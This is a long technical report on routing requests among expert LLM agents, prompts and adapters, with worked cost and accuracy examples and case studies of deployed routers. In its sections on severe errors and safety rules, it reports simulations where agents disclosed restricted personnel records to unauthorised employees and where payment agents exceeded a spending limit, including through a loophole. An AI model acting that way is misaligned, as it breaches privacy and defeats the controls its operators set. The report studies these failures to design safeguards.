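| Prompt | Average | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.390 | 4.054 | 3.638 | 4.896 | 4.693 |
| General expert role | 4.373 | 4.052 | 3.823 | 4.716 | 4.626 |
| Role chosen by embedding | 4.349 | 3.986 | 3.896 | 4.514 | 4.780 |
| Role chosen from a shortlist | 4.382 | 4.005 | 3.923 | 4.550 | 4.809 |

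The more careful shortlist method of choosing a role scored significantly higher than embedding alone, but it only brought the average back to about the level of having no role. Answers with a role had more expert detail and were harder to read.

The results varied by field and by type of question. In medicine, the shortlist method raised the average from 4.394 to 4.457, and in psychology from 4.389 to 4.445, though the evidence for psychology was weaker. In finance, law, science and technology, answers without a role had the highest average. Roles chosen from a shortlist did slightly better on requests for advice (4.403 against 4.376) and worse on requests for an explanation (4.319 against 4.435).

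Based on these figures, a perfect router that used a role only for advice would raise the average from 4.390 to an estimated 4.411 on a five-point scale. No user would notice an improvement of about 0.02. A company that cares much more about safety than clarity might still want the roles, because the average gives all six qualities equal weight.

The researchers wrote the test questions around the 38 roles, which probably made matching easier than it would be with real requests. GPT-4o mini is an old model, and a language model grading answers may prefer longer, more professional-sounding ones. Still, the result agrees with the earlier experiments in which role prompts did little for accuracy. Zheng and colleagues had trouble finding the best role automatically, much as routers fall short of the oracle when choosing between models.

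### Routing between procedures

Expert agents can differ in more than their roles. If the billing agent's prompt contains the approval rules and the legal agent's prompt does not, the two will perform very differently on a question about approvals. The potential gain from routing is therefore much larger than when the prompts differ only in role.

The right baseline in this case is one agent whose prompt contains the procedures for all three domains. Routing can beat it only if the extra instructions do harm, for example by distracting the model or conflicting with each other. In their experiment with mathematical hints, Yu and colleagues found that models did worse when the prompt also contained the hints for 89 other problems.

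That is encouraging for the routed design, but a real router would sometimes pick the wrong procedure, so its gain would be smaller. Three sets of company instructions would also distract a model much less than 89 irrelevant hints. With few domains, routing may therefore be only slightly better than a single well-organised prompt.

### Learning from feedback which agent to use

A router can also learn while the system is running. *Symphony-Coord* (Guan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of agent as a bandit problem, in which the router has to balance using the agent that has done best so far against trying others that might be better.

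Their system splits a request into subtasks and makes a shortlist of agents for each one, based on their descriptions, past success and recent reliability. It then picks the agent $j$ with the highest value of

$$x_j^\top\hat\theta + \beta\sqrt{x_j^\top A^{-1}x_j}$$

Here $x_j$ is a list of numbers about the agent: how well its description matches the subtask, how busy and how slow it is, its reputation from earlier work, and whether it is available. The weights $\hat\theta$, learned from feedback, turn these numbers into a predicted reward. The second term is an uncertainty bonus, which is large for unfamiliar combinations of these numbers and shrinks as the matrix $A$ accumulates more cases. The parameter $\beta$ sets how much the router explores.

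The system scored 8.5 to 22.0 points higher than a single agent on primary-school mathematics, 16.5 to 23.5 points higher on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 27.0 to 33.0 points higher on medical questions. These gains can't all be attributed to routing, because the system also splits up the work, can run several attempts and votes on the final answer. Voting alone improved GPT-4's medical answers in the Medprompt experiments. The system's average lead over the strongest rival multi-agent system was only 1.0 to 4.7 points, and that lead also reflects the whole system, not routing alone.

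The agents in such a pool may also run on different models, and then some of the gain comes from differences in their weights. The results are therefore weak evidence that routing between prompts on one model helps.

The formula is limited for expert agents because the weights $\hat\theta$ are the same for every agent, and only the match with the description depends on the subtask's subject. The router can learn how much weight to give descriptions in general, but it has no direct way to learn that the legal agent is unexpectedly good at questions about late fees. The descriptions therefore still have to be accurate.

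The feedback can also be misleading. An agent earns a bonus when its answer agrees with the vote, so if most agents make the same mistake, the router rewards the mistake. Guan and colleagues limit the size of this bonus and recommend outside checks. A company could instead use corrections from its billing clerks, which would arrive more slowly but be more reliable.

### Routing among adapters

The potential gain from routing is larger when each expert agent has its own adapter, as in *Adaptive Minds*, than when it has only a role prompt, because training can give each adapter abilities that the others lack.

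Zhao and colleagues tested each LoRA Land adapter on the task it was trained for, so their results show what this kind of routing could achieve without mistakes. A real router would lose some of the adapters' lead over GPT-4 whenever it confused two tasks. The loss may be small when tasks look as different as sorting legal documents and solving arithmetic problems. Billing and medical-benefits questions are harder to tell apart, since both can mention an invoice, a payment and a date.

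A router that chooses among adapters should also be able to send a request to the unchanged base model when no adapter is likely to help, as Hu and colleagues' gate can.

### When a separate router is needed

A single agent with a skill for each domain often doesn't need a separate router. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li merged groups of agents into single agents with skills, which used 54% fewer tokens at similar accuracy. The saving would be smaller for the company in the running example, because its router sends each request to one agent and its three agents don't have long exchanges with each other.

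Li found that the choice of skill stayed accurate up to a certain number of skills and then became much worse. Similar descriptions were a major cause of the drop, along with the number of skills. Choosing a broad group first and then a skill within it improved the results.

With only three domains, the company is unlikely to have too many skills, but their descriptions could easily overlap. If the billing skill covers "invoices and payments" and the benefits skill covers "medical costs", an invoice from a clinic fits both. Describing them as "invoices that suppliers send to the company" and "employees' own medical bills" would make the choice much easier. The same change would help a separate router that uses the descriptions.

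Cost gives little reason to prefer either design. At the November 2026 prices for GPT-6.2 Sol, combining all three 4,000-token prompts into one cached prompt would add about $0.0008 to a request that otherwise costs $0.0044. A call to a small routing model would add about $0.0001. The combined prompt stays in the cache when an employee changes the subject. Skills avoid most of its extra length.

A separate router makes more sense when the agents run on different models or adapters, since something has to choose the model before work starts. It also helps when agents need different permissions. For instance, a company may not want the agent that handles supplier invoices to have access to employees' medical claims. A router is also useful when there are many domains, because it can choose the domain before an agent picks a skill.

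If none of these reasons applies, the company can test whether routing helps by running the same past requests through one agent that has all the instructions, through the router, and through a system where a person chooses the right agent for each request. Suppose the single agent answers 85% correctly, the routed system 86%, and the system with a person choosing 88%. Separating the agents could then raise accuracy by as much as three percentage points, but routing errors currently remove two of those points, so clearer descriptions or a better router would help more than further work on the agents' roles.

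## What happens when the router is wrong

The damage from a routing error depends on how badly the wrong agent does. Let $r$ be the share of requests that the router sends to the right agent, $s$ the right agent's accuracy and $w$ the wrong agent's. The routed system's accuracy is then

$$rs + (1-r)w$$

The company could instead give every request to one general agent with accuracy $g$. If $g$ lies between $w$ and $s$, routing does better only when

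$$r > \frac{g-w}{s-w}$$

Suppose the general agent answers 80% of requests correctly and a wrong agent 60%. If the right agent answers 86% correctly, each correct choice gains 6 percentage points over the general agent and each error loses 20. The router then has to be right more than 77% of the time for routing to beat the general agent. If the right agent answers only 82% correctly, each correct choice gains 2 points, and the router has to be right more than 91% of the time. The next table keeps the general agent at 80% and varies the accuracy of the right and wrong agents.

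| Wrong agent's accuracy | Router accuracy needed, right agent at 86% | Router accuracy needed, right agent at 82% |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 25% | 50% |
| 60% | 77% | 91% |
| 20% | 91% | 97% |

These figures assume that misrouted requests are as hard as the rest. They are often vague or mixed, so the general agent may also do worse on them. If it answers only 70% of them correctly, misrouting lowers accuracy on them by 10 percentage points instead of 20. A company can measure the actual loss by running its misrouted requests through the general agent as well.

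Errors add up when one job needs several routing decisions. If a router is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets five decisions in a row right only 77% of the time ($0.95^5 \approx 0.77$). To get all five right 95% of the time, it would need about 99% accuracy on each. One wrong choice doesn't always spoil the job, but the more routing decisions a conversation needs, the more likely it is that at least one will be wrong.

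### Averages and rare requests

A router can have high overall accuracy and still fail on one kind of request. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) tested routers that divide requests about monitoring computer systems among four agents. Of the 351 requests, 289 belonged to the agent that maps data schemas, and almost all of those began with the word "map". A router that sent everything to that agent would score 82% while misrouting every request meant for the other three.

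Routing was weakest on requests for database queries. Many of them began with words like "Show me", so the keyword rules sent them to the agent that draws charts, or to no agent. A language model used alone routed most of them correctly. The combined router did worse because it applied the rules first and used the model only when no rule matched.

The company in the running example could have the same problem with legal requests. Suppose that it receives 1,000 requests, and the router correctly routes 99% of the 700 billing requests, 98% of the 250 medical benefits requests and 40% of the 50 legal requests, which are about contracts. Its overall accuracy is 95.8%, yet it misroutes 30 of the 50 legal requests. If a misrouted legal request costs $200 on average and any other misrouted request costs $2, the 30 legal errors cost $6,000 and the other 12 errors cost $24.

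*Runtime Burden Allocation for Structured LLM Routing in Agentic Expert Systems* (2026) found this pattern when it varied how much of the routing the language model had to do. Accuracy stayed near 89% on general chat in most set-ups, but it fell most on specialist routes such as software development.

Routing errors are also most common between agents that cover similar subjects. In *Macaron-V1* (2026), a router with four options was right on 99.1% of 6,448 requests, and most of its errors confused general chat with personal-assistant tasks. Those requests came from the training data, so accuracy on new requests is probably lower.

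### Mild errors

A routing error is mild if the wrong agent can still do the job. The company's expert agents share one base model, so the legal agent has the same general knowledge of invoices as the billing agent, although its prompt doesn't help. The error is severe if the request depends on something the wrong agent lacks, such as a document, a tool, a permission or a safety rule.

Experiments suggest that giving an agent a single irrelevant skill usually does little harm. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) ran 199 tasks with no skill, with the right skill, and with the wrong skill that ranked highest in a keyword search. Compared with no skill, the wrong skill initially did harm on 12 tasks, and the harm persisted on six. Correctness alone does not measure the effort an agent wastes reading and following the wrong instructions.

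Stronger models seem better at ignoring irrelevant skills. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested models with a library that contained only general skills, after all the tailored ones were removed. Claude scored 38.4%, 3.0 points above its score without skills, while Kimi fell 2.0 points below its score without skills and Qwen fell 0.8. Claude used a skill in only 16% of its runs, which probably helped it avoid a similar drop.

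Giving a model many irrelevant procedures, or skills, at once is much worse than giving it one. *EconSkills* (2026) tested agents that look up economic data on live websites. On the 210 tasks without a closely matching skill, agents succeeded 16.7% of the time with no skill and about 14.3% with five skills chosen by search. Loading the full library cut success across all 360 tasks from 28.1% to 11.4%, which is a reason not to replace a router with a single prompt containing every skill.

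A company still has to check that its own routing errors do little harm. Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured losses of almost 30 points from irrelevant details in a role prompt, and the wrong agent's prompt may contain many such details.

### Fine-tuned models outside their domain

The wrong agent could do much worse if it runs on a fine-tuned model, because training may have weakened abilities that the request needs. In an extreme case reported in *DACIP-RC* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned only to summarise meetings had an average F1 of 0.0 on classification tasks. The same model without that training scored 35.5 from a prompt with no examples. The zero suggests that the tuned model had stopped producing usable labels, regardless of how well it could still interpret the text.

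*Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) studied Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics and then by reinforcement learning. On a general test of calling software tools, its accuracy was nearly zero, compared with 89.4% for the base model. Further training on 100 examples of tool use in mathematics raised accuracy substantially, so the earlier training had suppressed much of the ability without erasing it. Even so, a user routed to the model by mistake before that further training would have seen nearly all tool calls fail.

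Other fine-tuned models lose much less accuracy when a question is misrouted. *Adaptive Minds* tested reasoning adapters for medicine, finance and other fields on each other's questions, and misrouting between them would hardly matter. The medical adapter scored 66.7% on finance questions, compared with 66.0% for the base model, and the finance adapter scored 75.4% on medical questions, compared with 75.0% for the medical adapter.

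The same study also found that sending each question to an adapter lowered the score by 20.7 points, compared with the base model, on a graduate-level science test that matched none of the adapters. The study attributes this loss to the format of the answers, which the strict grading program often rejected. When the base model consulted the adapters but wrote the final answer itself, its score was within 1.3 points of its score without them.

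Broad training on a domain also seems fairly safe. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) examined general models trained further on large collections of code or mathematics. The models forgot a low to moderate amount, and larger models forgot less.

Narrow training on one form of output therefore carries the greatest risk when the router is wrong. If a tuned model scores 86% in its domain and close to zero outside it, and a general agent scores 80%, the router needs to be right 93% of the time to match the general agent. None of these studies directly compared using the wrong domain's prompt with using the wrong domain's adapter, which would require sending the same requests to one base model under both conditions.

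### Severe errors: missing documents and excess access

A single agent that picks its own skills can make a severe error by picking none. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) added irrelevant skills to a library and recorded which skills agents loaded.

| Irrelevant skills added | Runs with no skill loaded | Share of the needed skills loaded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 73.5% |
| 10 | 13.0% | 67.8% |
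| 100 | 27.9% | 52.9% |
| 1,000 | 50.8% | 27.6% |

Agents loaded a wrong skill in only 2.3% of cases. When the library was crowded, the usual result was that agents worked without the instructions they needed. Even when the library contained no irrelevant skills, agents loaded nothing in about one run in eleven.

The most detailed study of a router missing the right agent comes from Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, which simulates office work with groups of agents. In one simulation, a software contract worth $180,000 a year needs a review within 12 hours:

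1. A legal agent, a commercial agent and a general analyst each state how confident they are and how long they would need.
2. A router picks one of them. Only the legal agent can open the company's policies.
3. The router condenses the review into a summary that has no field for the reviewer's identity.
4. An approval agent sees only the summary and decides what to do with the contract.

The researchers planted three defects in the contract. The decisive one was a clause that let subcontractors store data in any country, although company policy restricts storage to the European Economic Area. The wording looks ordinary, so a reviewer has to read the policy to confirm the breach.

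Across ten models, the router did not select the legal agent in 149 of 240 runs (62%). On the decisive clause, the legal agent's detection score averaged 84.1% and the general analyst's averaged 35.4%. These scores include half credit for raising a concern without identifying the policy conflict.

Ma and colleagues designed the simulation to encourage routing errors, so 62% is not an estimate of how often ordinary routers err. The router's instructions made the deadline its main target, and the legal agent's instructions pushed it to estimate several days, so the router was partly following its instructions when it chose a faster reviewer. When the researchers relaxed the deadline in the router's instructions, errors fell from 23 in 30 runs to 6. When they instead added a written register of each agent's verified abilities, errors fell to 16.

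Later steps also prevented most of the damage. In 126 runs, the reviewer did not fully detect the decisive problem, but the summary still contained some warning. In another 33, the summary contained no warning, but the approval agent stopped the contract anyway. The problem got past approval in only six runs. A company without a separate approval step would have had less protection.

An agent can also have more access than the person asking. In another simulation by Ma and colleagues, an employee's assistant passes a harmless planning question to a specialist in personnel, finance or security. The specialist can read the full record, while the employee is allowed to see only some of its fields. The specialist disclosed restricted information to the assistant in 73 of 90 runs, and the assistant passed it on to the employee in 70 of those.

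In the running example, a routing error could have the same effect. If a manager's question about an invoice reaches the medical-benefits agent, that agent may look up an employee's claims to answer it. Permissions should therefore depend on who is asking as well as on the agent.

### How an early error spreads

Routing happens near the start of a job, so a mistake there can affect everything that follows. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the point where each went wrong. Of these, 59 came from CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of experts for each question. In a fifth of the CaptainAgent failures, the trouble began when the manager gave the team a wrong or garbled task, so the experts worked on the wrong question.

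The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often managers hand over the wrong task or how often a team recovers. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but agents acted on it in only seven. When an agent responded to a problem, it usually retried or made a new plan without correcting the mistaken assumption. No response fully removed the original error.

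The exact shares are uncertain because a language model, Claude, did the annotation. In runs where human annotators had marked a decisive step, the starting point Claude marked was within one step of it 59% of the time.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, deliberately added false information to multi-agent workflows to measure how errors spread. They tested three Qwen models in six kinds of workflow, using questions that require facts from several documents. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 points, depending on the model, when the false information was in the input that all the agents shared, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it.

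These were factual errors, not routing errors, but the comparison suggests passing on the employee's original message as a precaution. If a router wrongly writes "supplier invoice" in a summary that every later agent reads, the label can mislead all of them. The original message gives the next agent a chance to notice the mistake. In the usual routed design, however, only one agent answers, so no other agent can outvote it.

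Fixing the right step matters too. Yu and colleagues disabled individual agents' functions in their workflows, which reduced average accuracy from about 0.32 to 0.17. Their method estimates how much of each agent's decline comes from agents earlier in the chain, then picks the agent with the largest remaining decline. Restoring that one agent's original role prompt brought accuracy back to about 0.31. Likewise, a company investigating bad billing answers should check the routing before rewriting the billing prompt.

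### Calibrated confidence and a fallback

A router can send uncertain requests to a fallback. The threshold for router accuracy also applies to a single request, so the expert agent is the better bet only if the router's estimated probability of being right is above it. Suppose the router is 97% sure about 800 of 1,000 requests and 62% sure about the other 200, and that these estimates are accurate. Its overall accuracy is 90%. With the general agent at 80% and a wrong agent at 60%, using the general agent for the uncertain requests has this effect:

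| Right agent's accuracy | Every request to an expert | Uncertain requests to the general agent |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 83.4% | 84.2% |
| 82% | 79.8% | 81.1% |

In the second row, the router without a fallback does slightly worse than the general agent alone. With the fallback, it does slightly better.

The method works only if the router's confidence is calibrated, meaning that choices made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Asking the agents how confident they are is a poor substitute. Ma and colleagues compared each agent's self-rating with its measured ability on a scale from 0 to 1, and found that the commercial agent rated itself 0.148 too high on average. Letting the agents compete for the contract led the general analyst to make more assertive claims in 12 of 30 runs and less assertive ones in 7.

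A safer method is to adjust the router's confidence scores by comparing past scores with the correct labels, as Switchcraft's correction step does. This needs labelled requests but adds almost nothing to the cost of a call. The general agent also needs access to every domain's documents, or falling back to it won't make a severe error any less severe.

A person is a much more expensive fallback. If a clerk spends $2 worth of time on each of the 200 uncertain requests in every 1,000, the cost is $400, compared with about $4.40 for cached calls to GPT-6.2 Sol on all 1,000. A person therefore makes sense for a few requests where a mistake would be expensive, such as a contract near its termination date.

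### Asking the user

The router could ask the user a question when two labels are about equally likely, such as "Is this an invoice from a supplier or your own medical bill?" This should help most with vague requests. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (Gillespie and Perry, 2026) found that F1 on such requests fell by 16 to 23 points as the number of agents grew from 10 to 110.

The evidence that agents fail to ask questions is stronger than the evidence that asking raises accuracy. In all 90 runs of the simulation with restricted records, Ma and colleagues let the specialist ask the assistant questions. Specialists did so in six runs and never asked who the employee was or what that person was allowed to see. Wang and colleagues found that agents failed to ask for clarification in 12 of their failed runs, and in six of those the problem began when the task was handed over. A company should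 therefore write a rule for when to ask rather than rely on the model to decide.

Asking the employee a clarifying question takes up their time. If the answer always identifies the right agent, it raises expected accuracy from the general agent's 80% to the expert's 86%. When a mistake costs $2, that improvement is worth 12 cents, which is what an employee paid $50 an hour earns in about nine seconds. Asking is therefore hardly worthwhile for routine questions if there is a good fallback, but the improvement is worth $12 when a mistake costs $200.

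### Letting an agent hand a request back

The chosen agent has access to its own instructions and tools, so it may detect an error that the router missed. *System 1 agents* (2026) tested whether agents that use small decision models to choose tools would decline requests outside their scope. They declined 87.0% to 94.5% of 307 such requests. The trade-off is that they also made no tool call for 1.0% to 3.3% of valid requests.

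Suppose the router misroutes 50 of 1,000 requests, and the right agent answers 86% of requests correctly while a wrong one answers 60%. If agents hand back 90% of the misrouted requests (45) and 2% of the others (19), and the general agent answers all of these, overall accuracy rises from 84.7% to 85.5%. The 64 extra calls cost about 28 cents with GPT-6.2 Sol, and the employees who sent those requests wait longer.

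The real benefit may be smaller, because the hardest requests to decline were those where a tool did the right kind of task but could not use the input. An example is a clinic's invoice sent to a billing agent that can only process invoices from suppliers. *System 1 agents* also did not test what happens after an agent declines.

An agent that receives a request by mistake should return it to the router with a reason, such as "this employee is asking about health cover", and the router should then exclude that agent. Otherwise the router may well make the same choice again. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an agent's earlier state would not have helped in 56 of 95 failed runs, because the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping. Limiting each request to one return, followed by the fallback, prevents two agents from passing the request back and forth.

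### Using two agents for mixed requests

Some requests need more than one agent, such as when a user asks about both the cover for a scan and how to pay for it. The router can then send the request to two agents and merge their replies, as in LangChain's design.

*MedRouter* (2026) provides some evidence that combining specialists can help. Its system chooses one or more medical models for each question, and a general model writes the final answer. The system correctly answered 332 questions that none of the specialists answered correctly, apparently by combining useful parts of their answers. On other questions, it gave a wrong answer even though a specialist it consulted had the right one.

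Consulting several adapters for every request can lower accuracy. In a test of *Adaptive Minds* on 100 multiple-choice questions, the base model alone scored 56%, routing to one adapter scored 62%, and a process that could consult several adapters scored 58%. On the finance questions, that process scored 40% and the base model alone scored 65%. In a separate timing test, the process took about two and a half times as long as routing to one adapter.

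Calling two agents and then combining their answers in a final call would cost roughly three times as much as one call, or about 1.3 cents with cached prompts on GPT-6.2 Sol. That is worth paying when a question has two parts, but the fallback is usually cheaper and simpler when it has only one.

### Safety rules that apply in every domain

If only the medical-benefits agent has the rule against revealing medical claims, one routing error can send a request to an agent without that rule. Copying the shared rules into every agent's prompt avoids this. On GPT-6.2 Sol, 300 tokens of cached rules cost about 0.003 cents per request.

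A rule in the prompt reduces failures but doesn't eliminate them. Almost three in ten attacks succeeded even with the long safety-monitor prompt that Hu and colleagues tested. Rules should also be short, to limit any loss of accuracy.

Firm limits belong in the software that carries out the action. In another simulation by Ma and colleagues, five service agents could each grant a customer up to $20, but company policy limited the total to $40 per quarter. The limit was in a handbook that the agents could search. In 47 of 60 runs, payments that were each permitted added up to more than $40. Ma and colleagues then made the payment system check the customer's total before every payment, and none of 20 new runs exceeded the limit. However, the agents found another loophole, in which one agent paid an amount that the finance agent had just refused to approve for another.

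The researchers repaired the other two simulations in a similar way. In the restricted-records simulation, the software attached the employee's identity and list of permitted fields to each handover. In 20 new runs, no restricted field reached the employee, and the assistant still gave a relevant reply every time. In the contract-review simulation, approval now required evidence of a real legal review, and all 20 contracts went to a person instead of being signed.

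Each repair ran on only one model. Even with no failures in 20 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 16%. All 20 contracts had defects, so the test doesn't show how often the new check would delay a good contract. Those delays could be the repair's main drawback.

### Logging errors by class

A complete router failure, such as the one when OpenAI launched GPT-5, is easy to notice. But if a system receives few legal requests, its router can misdirect most of them for months without anyone noticing. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) suggests a theoretical explanation but offers no experiment. A request can go to the wrong specialist because it resembles that specialist's usual work. The answer still sounds authoritative, and the feedback that would expose the mistake arrives late.

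The log should record the original message, the router's choice and confidence, any return or fallback, and the correct label once someone has established it. The company can then calculate accuracy for each domain, but the result is unreliable when the sample is small. The rarest class in the study of IT operations, for example, had only three requests. To show with 95% confidence that the router misroutes fewer than 5% of legal requests, the company needs about 60 legal requests without an error. Labelling them costs about $50 if a reviewer paid $50 an hour takes a minute on each.

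Finding those 60 takes more work because, if legal requests make up 5% of the total, a random sample would need about 1,200 requests to contain 60 of them. Reviewing only what the legal agent received would be quicker, but it would miss every legal request that went elsewhere. The reviewer also has to search the billing and benefits logs, perhaps for words such as "contract" or "liability", and read the requests that agents handed back.

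## What deployed services show

Services with real users run into problems that benchmarks miss, such as customers who won't wait for a better answer. Results from these services are harder to interpret than benchmark results because companies choose what to publish and often change several things at once.

### The GPT-5 router in ChatGPT

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to the *GPT-5 System Card*, the router based its choice on the type of conversation, the complexity of the question, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on signals from real use, including when users switched models themselves.

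GPT-5's router failed on launch day. In a post the next day, reproduced in Willison (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the router had been down for "a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". The fast model presumably answered in the meantime, though Altman didn't say so. OpenAI promised to adjust how the router decided, show users which model was answering, and make it easier to turn on reasoning manually. It also let Plus subscribers go back to GPT-4o, an older model it had removed at launch. That option ended on February 13, 2026, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026).

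*GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reported that many users blamed the router and resented their loss of control. But *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reported that the most common complaint was about losing GPT-4o. The backlash is therefore a poor measure of how much people disliked routing.

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan, according to release notes cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. These users then got the fast model unless they chose reasoning themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that, shortly after the launch, Altman said the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among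 free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Reasoning costs OpenAI more and can take minutes, and an unnamed source said the delays had reduced the number of daily users. OpenAI said it made the change because free and Go users preferred the standard chat.

OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, which it would have had little reason to do if the router mostly made bad choices. Speed and cost therefore seem likelier reasons for the removal than accuracy.

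This router chose between models according to difficulty, so the episode doesn't show how well routing between prompted experts works. The delay also matters less for the company in the running example, because its three agents share one model and should take about the same time to respond. Reliability is more relevant. The company needs a default agent for when the router is down, and employees should be able to see which agent is answering and switch to another.

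The router had also been sending conversations with signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them, so free and Go users lost this safeguard when OpenAI removed the router. OpenAI justified the removal by citing the new default model's better safety scores.

### OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning in stages. It stopped accepting new customers on May 7, 2026, and from July 2 it excluded customers that hadn't run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027.

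Existing tuned models run only until OpenAI retires their base models. On October 23, 2026, it removed tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. The GPT-4.1 nano base model dated from April 2025, so a customer could have used a tuned version for about 18 months at most.

OpenAI recommends replacing tuned models with newer general ones, such as GPT-5.4 nano for a tuned GPT-4.1 nano. It makes the same recommendation for every customer and task and publishes no comparison to support it, though a newer model may well be good enough.

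The decision is weak evidence about accuracy because a provider may close a service for other reasons, such as low demand or a more profitable use for its chips. In *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer guessed that the aim was to save money. OpenAI also scheduled three tools for prompts and agents to shut down on November 30, 2026: its store of reusable prompts, its Agent Builder and its Evals platform for testing. Those shutdowns are similarly weak evidence that prompts don't work.

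The two kinds of closure affect customers differently. A company can copy its prompts into its own code, as OpenAI advises, but it can't take a tuned OpenAI model elsewhere because OpenAI keeps the weights.

Open-weight models avoid this problem because a company can download the weights, train them on rented machines and run the result for as long as it likes. Several companies now do this for products with many users.

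### Intercom's change from prompts to training

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, has tried both approaches in the same product. Its agent, Fin, answers customers' questions using each business's help articles. The company has since renamed itself Fin, according to Compare the Cloud's *Fin Voice 2 ships with a purpose-built model*.

In early 2026, Fergal Reid, Intercom's chief AI officer, said on the podcast Chain of Thought that fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 had shown no overall gain over better prompts in early tests on real customers. Intercom therefore spent the next year or more improving its prompts and moving to better general models as they came out.

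Reid gave two main reasons why the team later turned to training. General models had become more capable than Fin's core task required, so a cheaper open model could do some of the work. Training also gave the team finer control over when Fin should pass a customer to a person, which they had spent a long time trying to specify in the prompt. Reid gave no figures for the improvement in control, but it fits the earlier evidence that training helps most when a rule is hard to write down.

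Intercom's first large saving came from a supporting task, rewriting the customer's question in a standard form before Fin searches for an answer. Intercom had been using GPT-4.1 for this, at a cost Reid recalled as perhaps $250,000 a month. A trained Qwen model with 14 billion weights replaced it and saved almost all of that money. However, Fin's product page lists a cost reduction of only 12.5% for its question summariser compared with frontier models. The two figures may measure different things, but the larger one shouldn't be taken as exact.

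In spring 2026, Intercom also replaced the general model that wrote Fin's answers. Nearly all of Fin's English chat and email conversations moved to a trained model called Apex 1.0, according to Fin's *The age of vertical models is here*. VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6* published the company's figures:

| Model answering in Fin | Issues resolved without a person |
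|---|---|
| Apex 1.0 | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.6% |

Apex also cost about a fifth as much as using the frontier models directly and answered 0.6 seconds faster than the next-fastest model. Intercom would not name the open-weight model it built Apex from, but said the model had hundreds of billions of weights. Apex is therefore much larger than the small specialist models in most of the research.

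Reid's team had found that slower answers almost always led to more resolutions, perhaps because customers took the delay as a sign of work. Apex answered faster, so if that effect mattered here, it would have reduced Apex's resolutions, which makes the result slightly more convincing.

Intercom has a clear interest in the result, though. It charges $0.99 for each resolved issue, so two more resolutions per hundred conversations bring in about $2. Soon after the launch, it began selling its models to other developers. Its announcement, *Never stop disrupting yourself; introducing the Fin API platform*, claimed that Apex had beaten every frontier model in six months of tests on real customers.

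Some of the other published gains can't be attributed to a single cause. One gaming customer's resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75%, but Fin had been running on Sonnet 4.0, an older model, so a newer general model might have produced part of that gain. Intercom called the increase the largest it had ever seen, so it isn't typical. Apex 2.0 produced 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0, but it combined new training data with a stronger base model.

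Fin has a small trained router too. It decides whether Fin should continue the conversation, offer a transfer to a person or hand the conversation over. The company reports that the router is over 98% accurate and half a second faster than routing with a language model. If few conversations need a person, the router could reach that accuracy and still miss many of those that do.

Reid also argued against writing a separate prompt for each business customer. Changing one part of a prompt can affect behaviour elsewhere, and hundreds of slightly different prompts are hard to test and improve. Three domain prompts are much easier to maintain, but each still needs its own tests.

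### Cursor's coding models

Cursor, a coding tool, began by selling access to other companies' general models and later trained its own. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes two phases of training, first more pretraining to improve the model's knowledge of code and then reinforcement learning. The base was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and the training closely imitated the real Cursor environment (Rush, *A technical report on Composer 2*).

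By July 2026, Cursor had published these results for its next version, Composer 2.5, on tasks taken from real Cursor sessions:

| Model and setting | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Max | 72.9% | $18.02 |
| GPT-5.5, Extra High | 64.3% | $4.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Max | 63.8% | $7.59 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 |
| GPT-5.5, High | 62.6% | $3.59 |

Composer 2.5 came within about a point of GPT-5.5's best score at an eighth of the cost. Fable 5 scored almost ten points higher but cost 33 times as much. The general model might be worth its price to a developer with a difficult bug, but probably not to one making hundreds of routine edits.

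Cursor designed the test, set the price of its own model, Composer, and had trained it for the same environment. It also had a commercial reason to want an alternative to other companies' models. The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2* points out that Cursor depended on models from two companies it competed with. But Cursor still sold those models and published a table in which its own came ninth, which makes the scores somewhat more credible.

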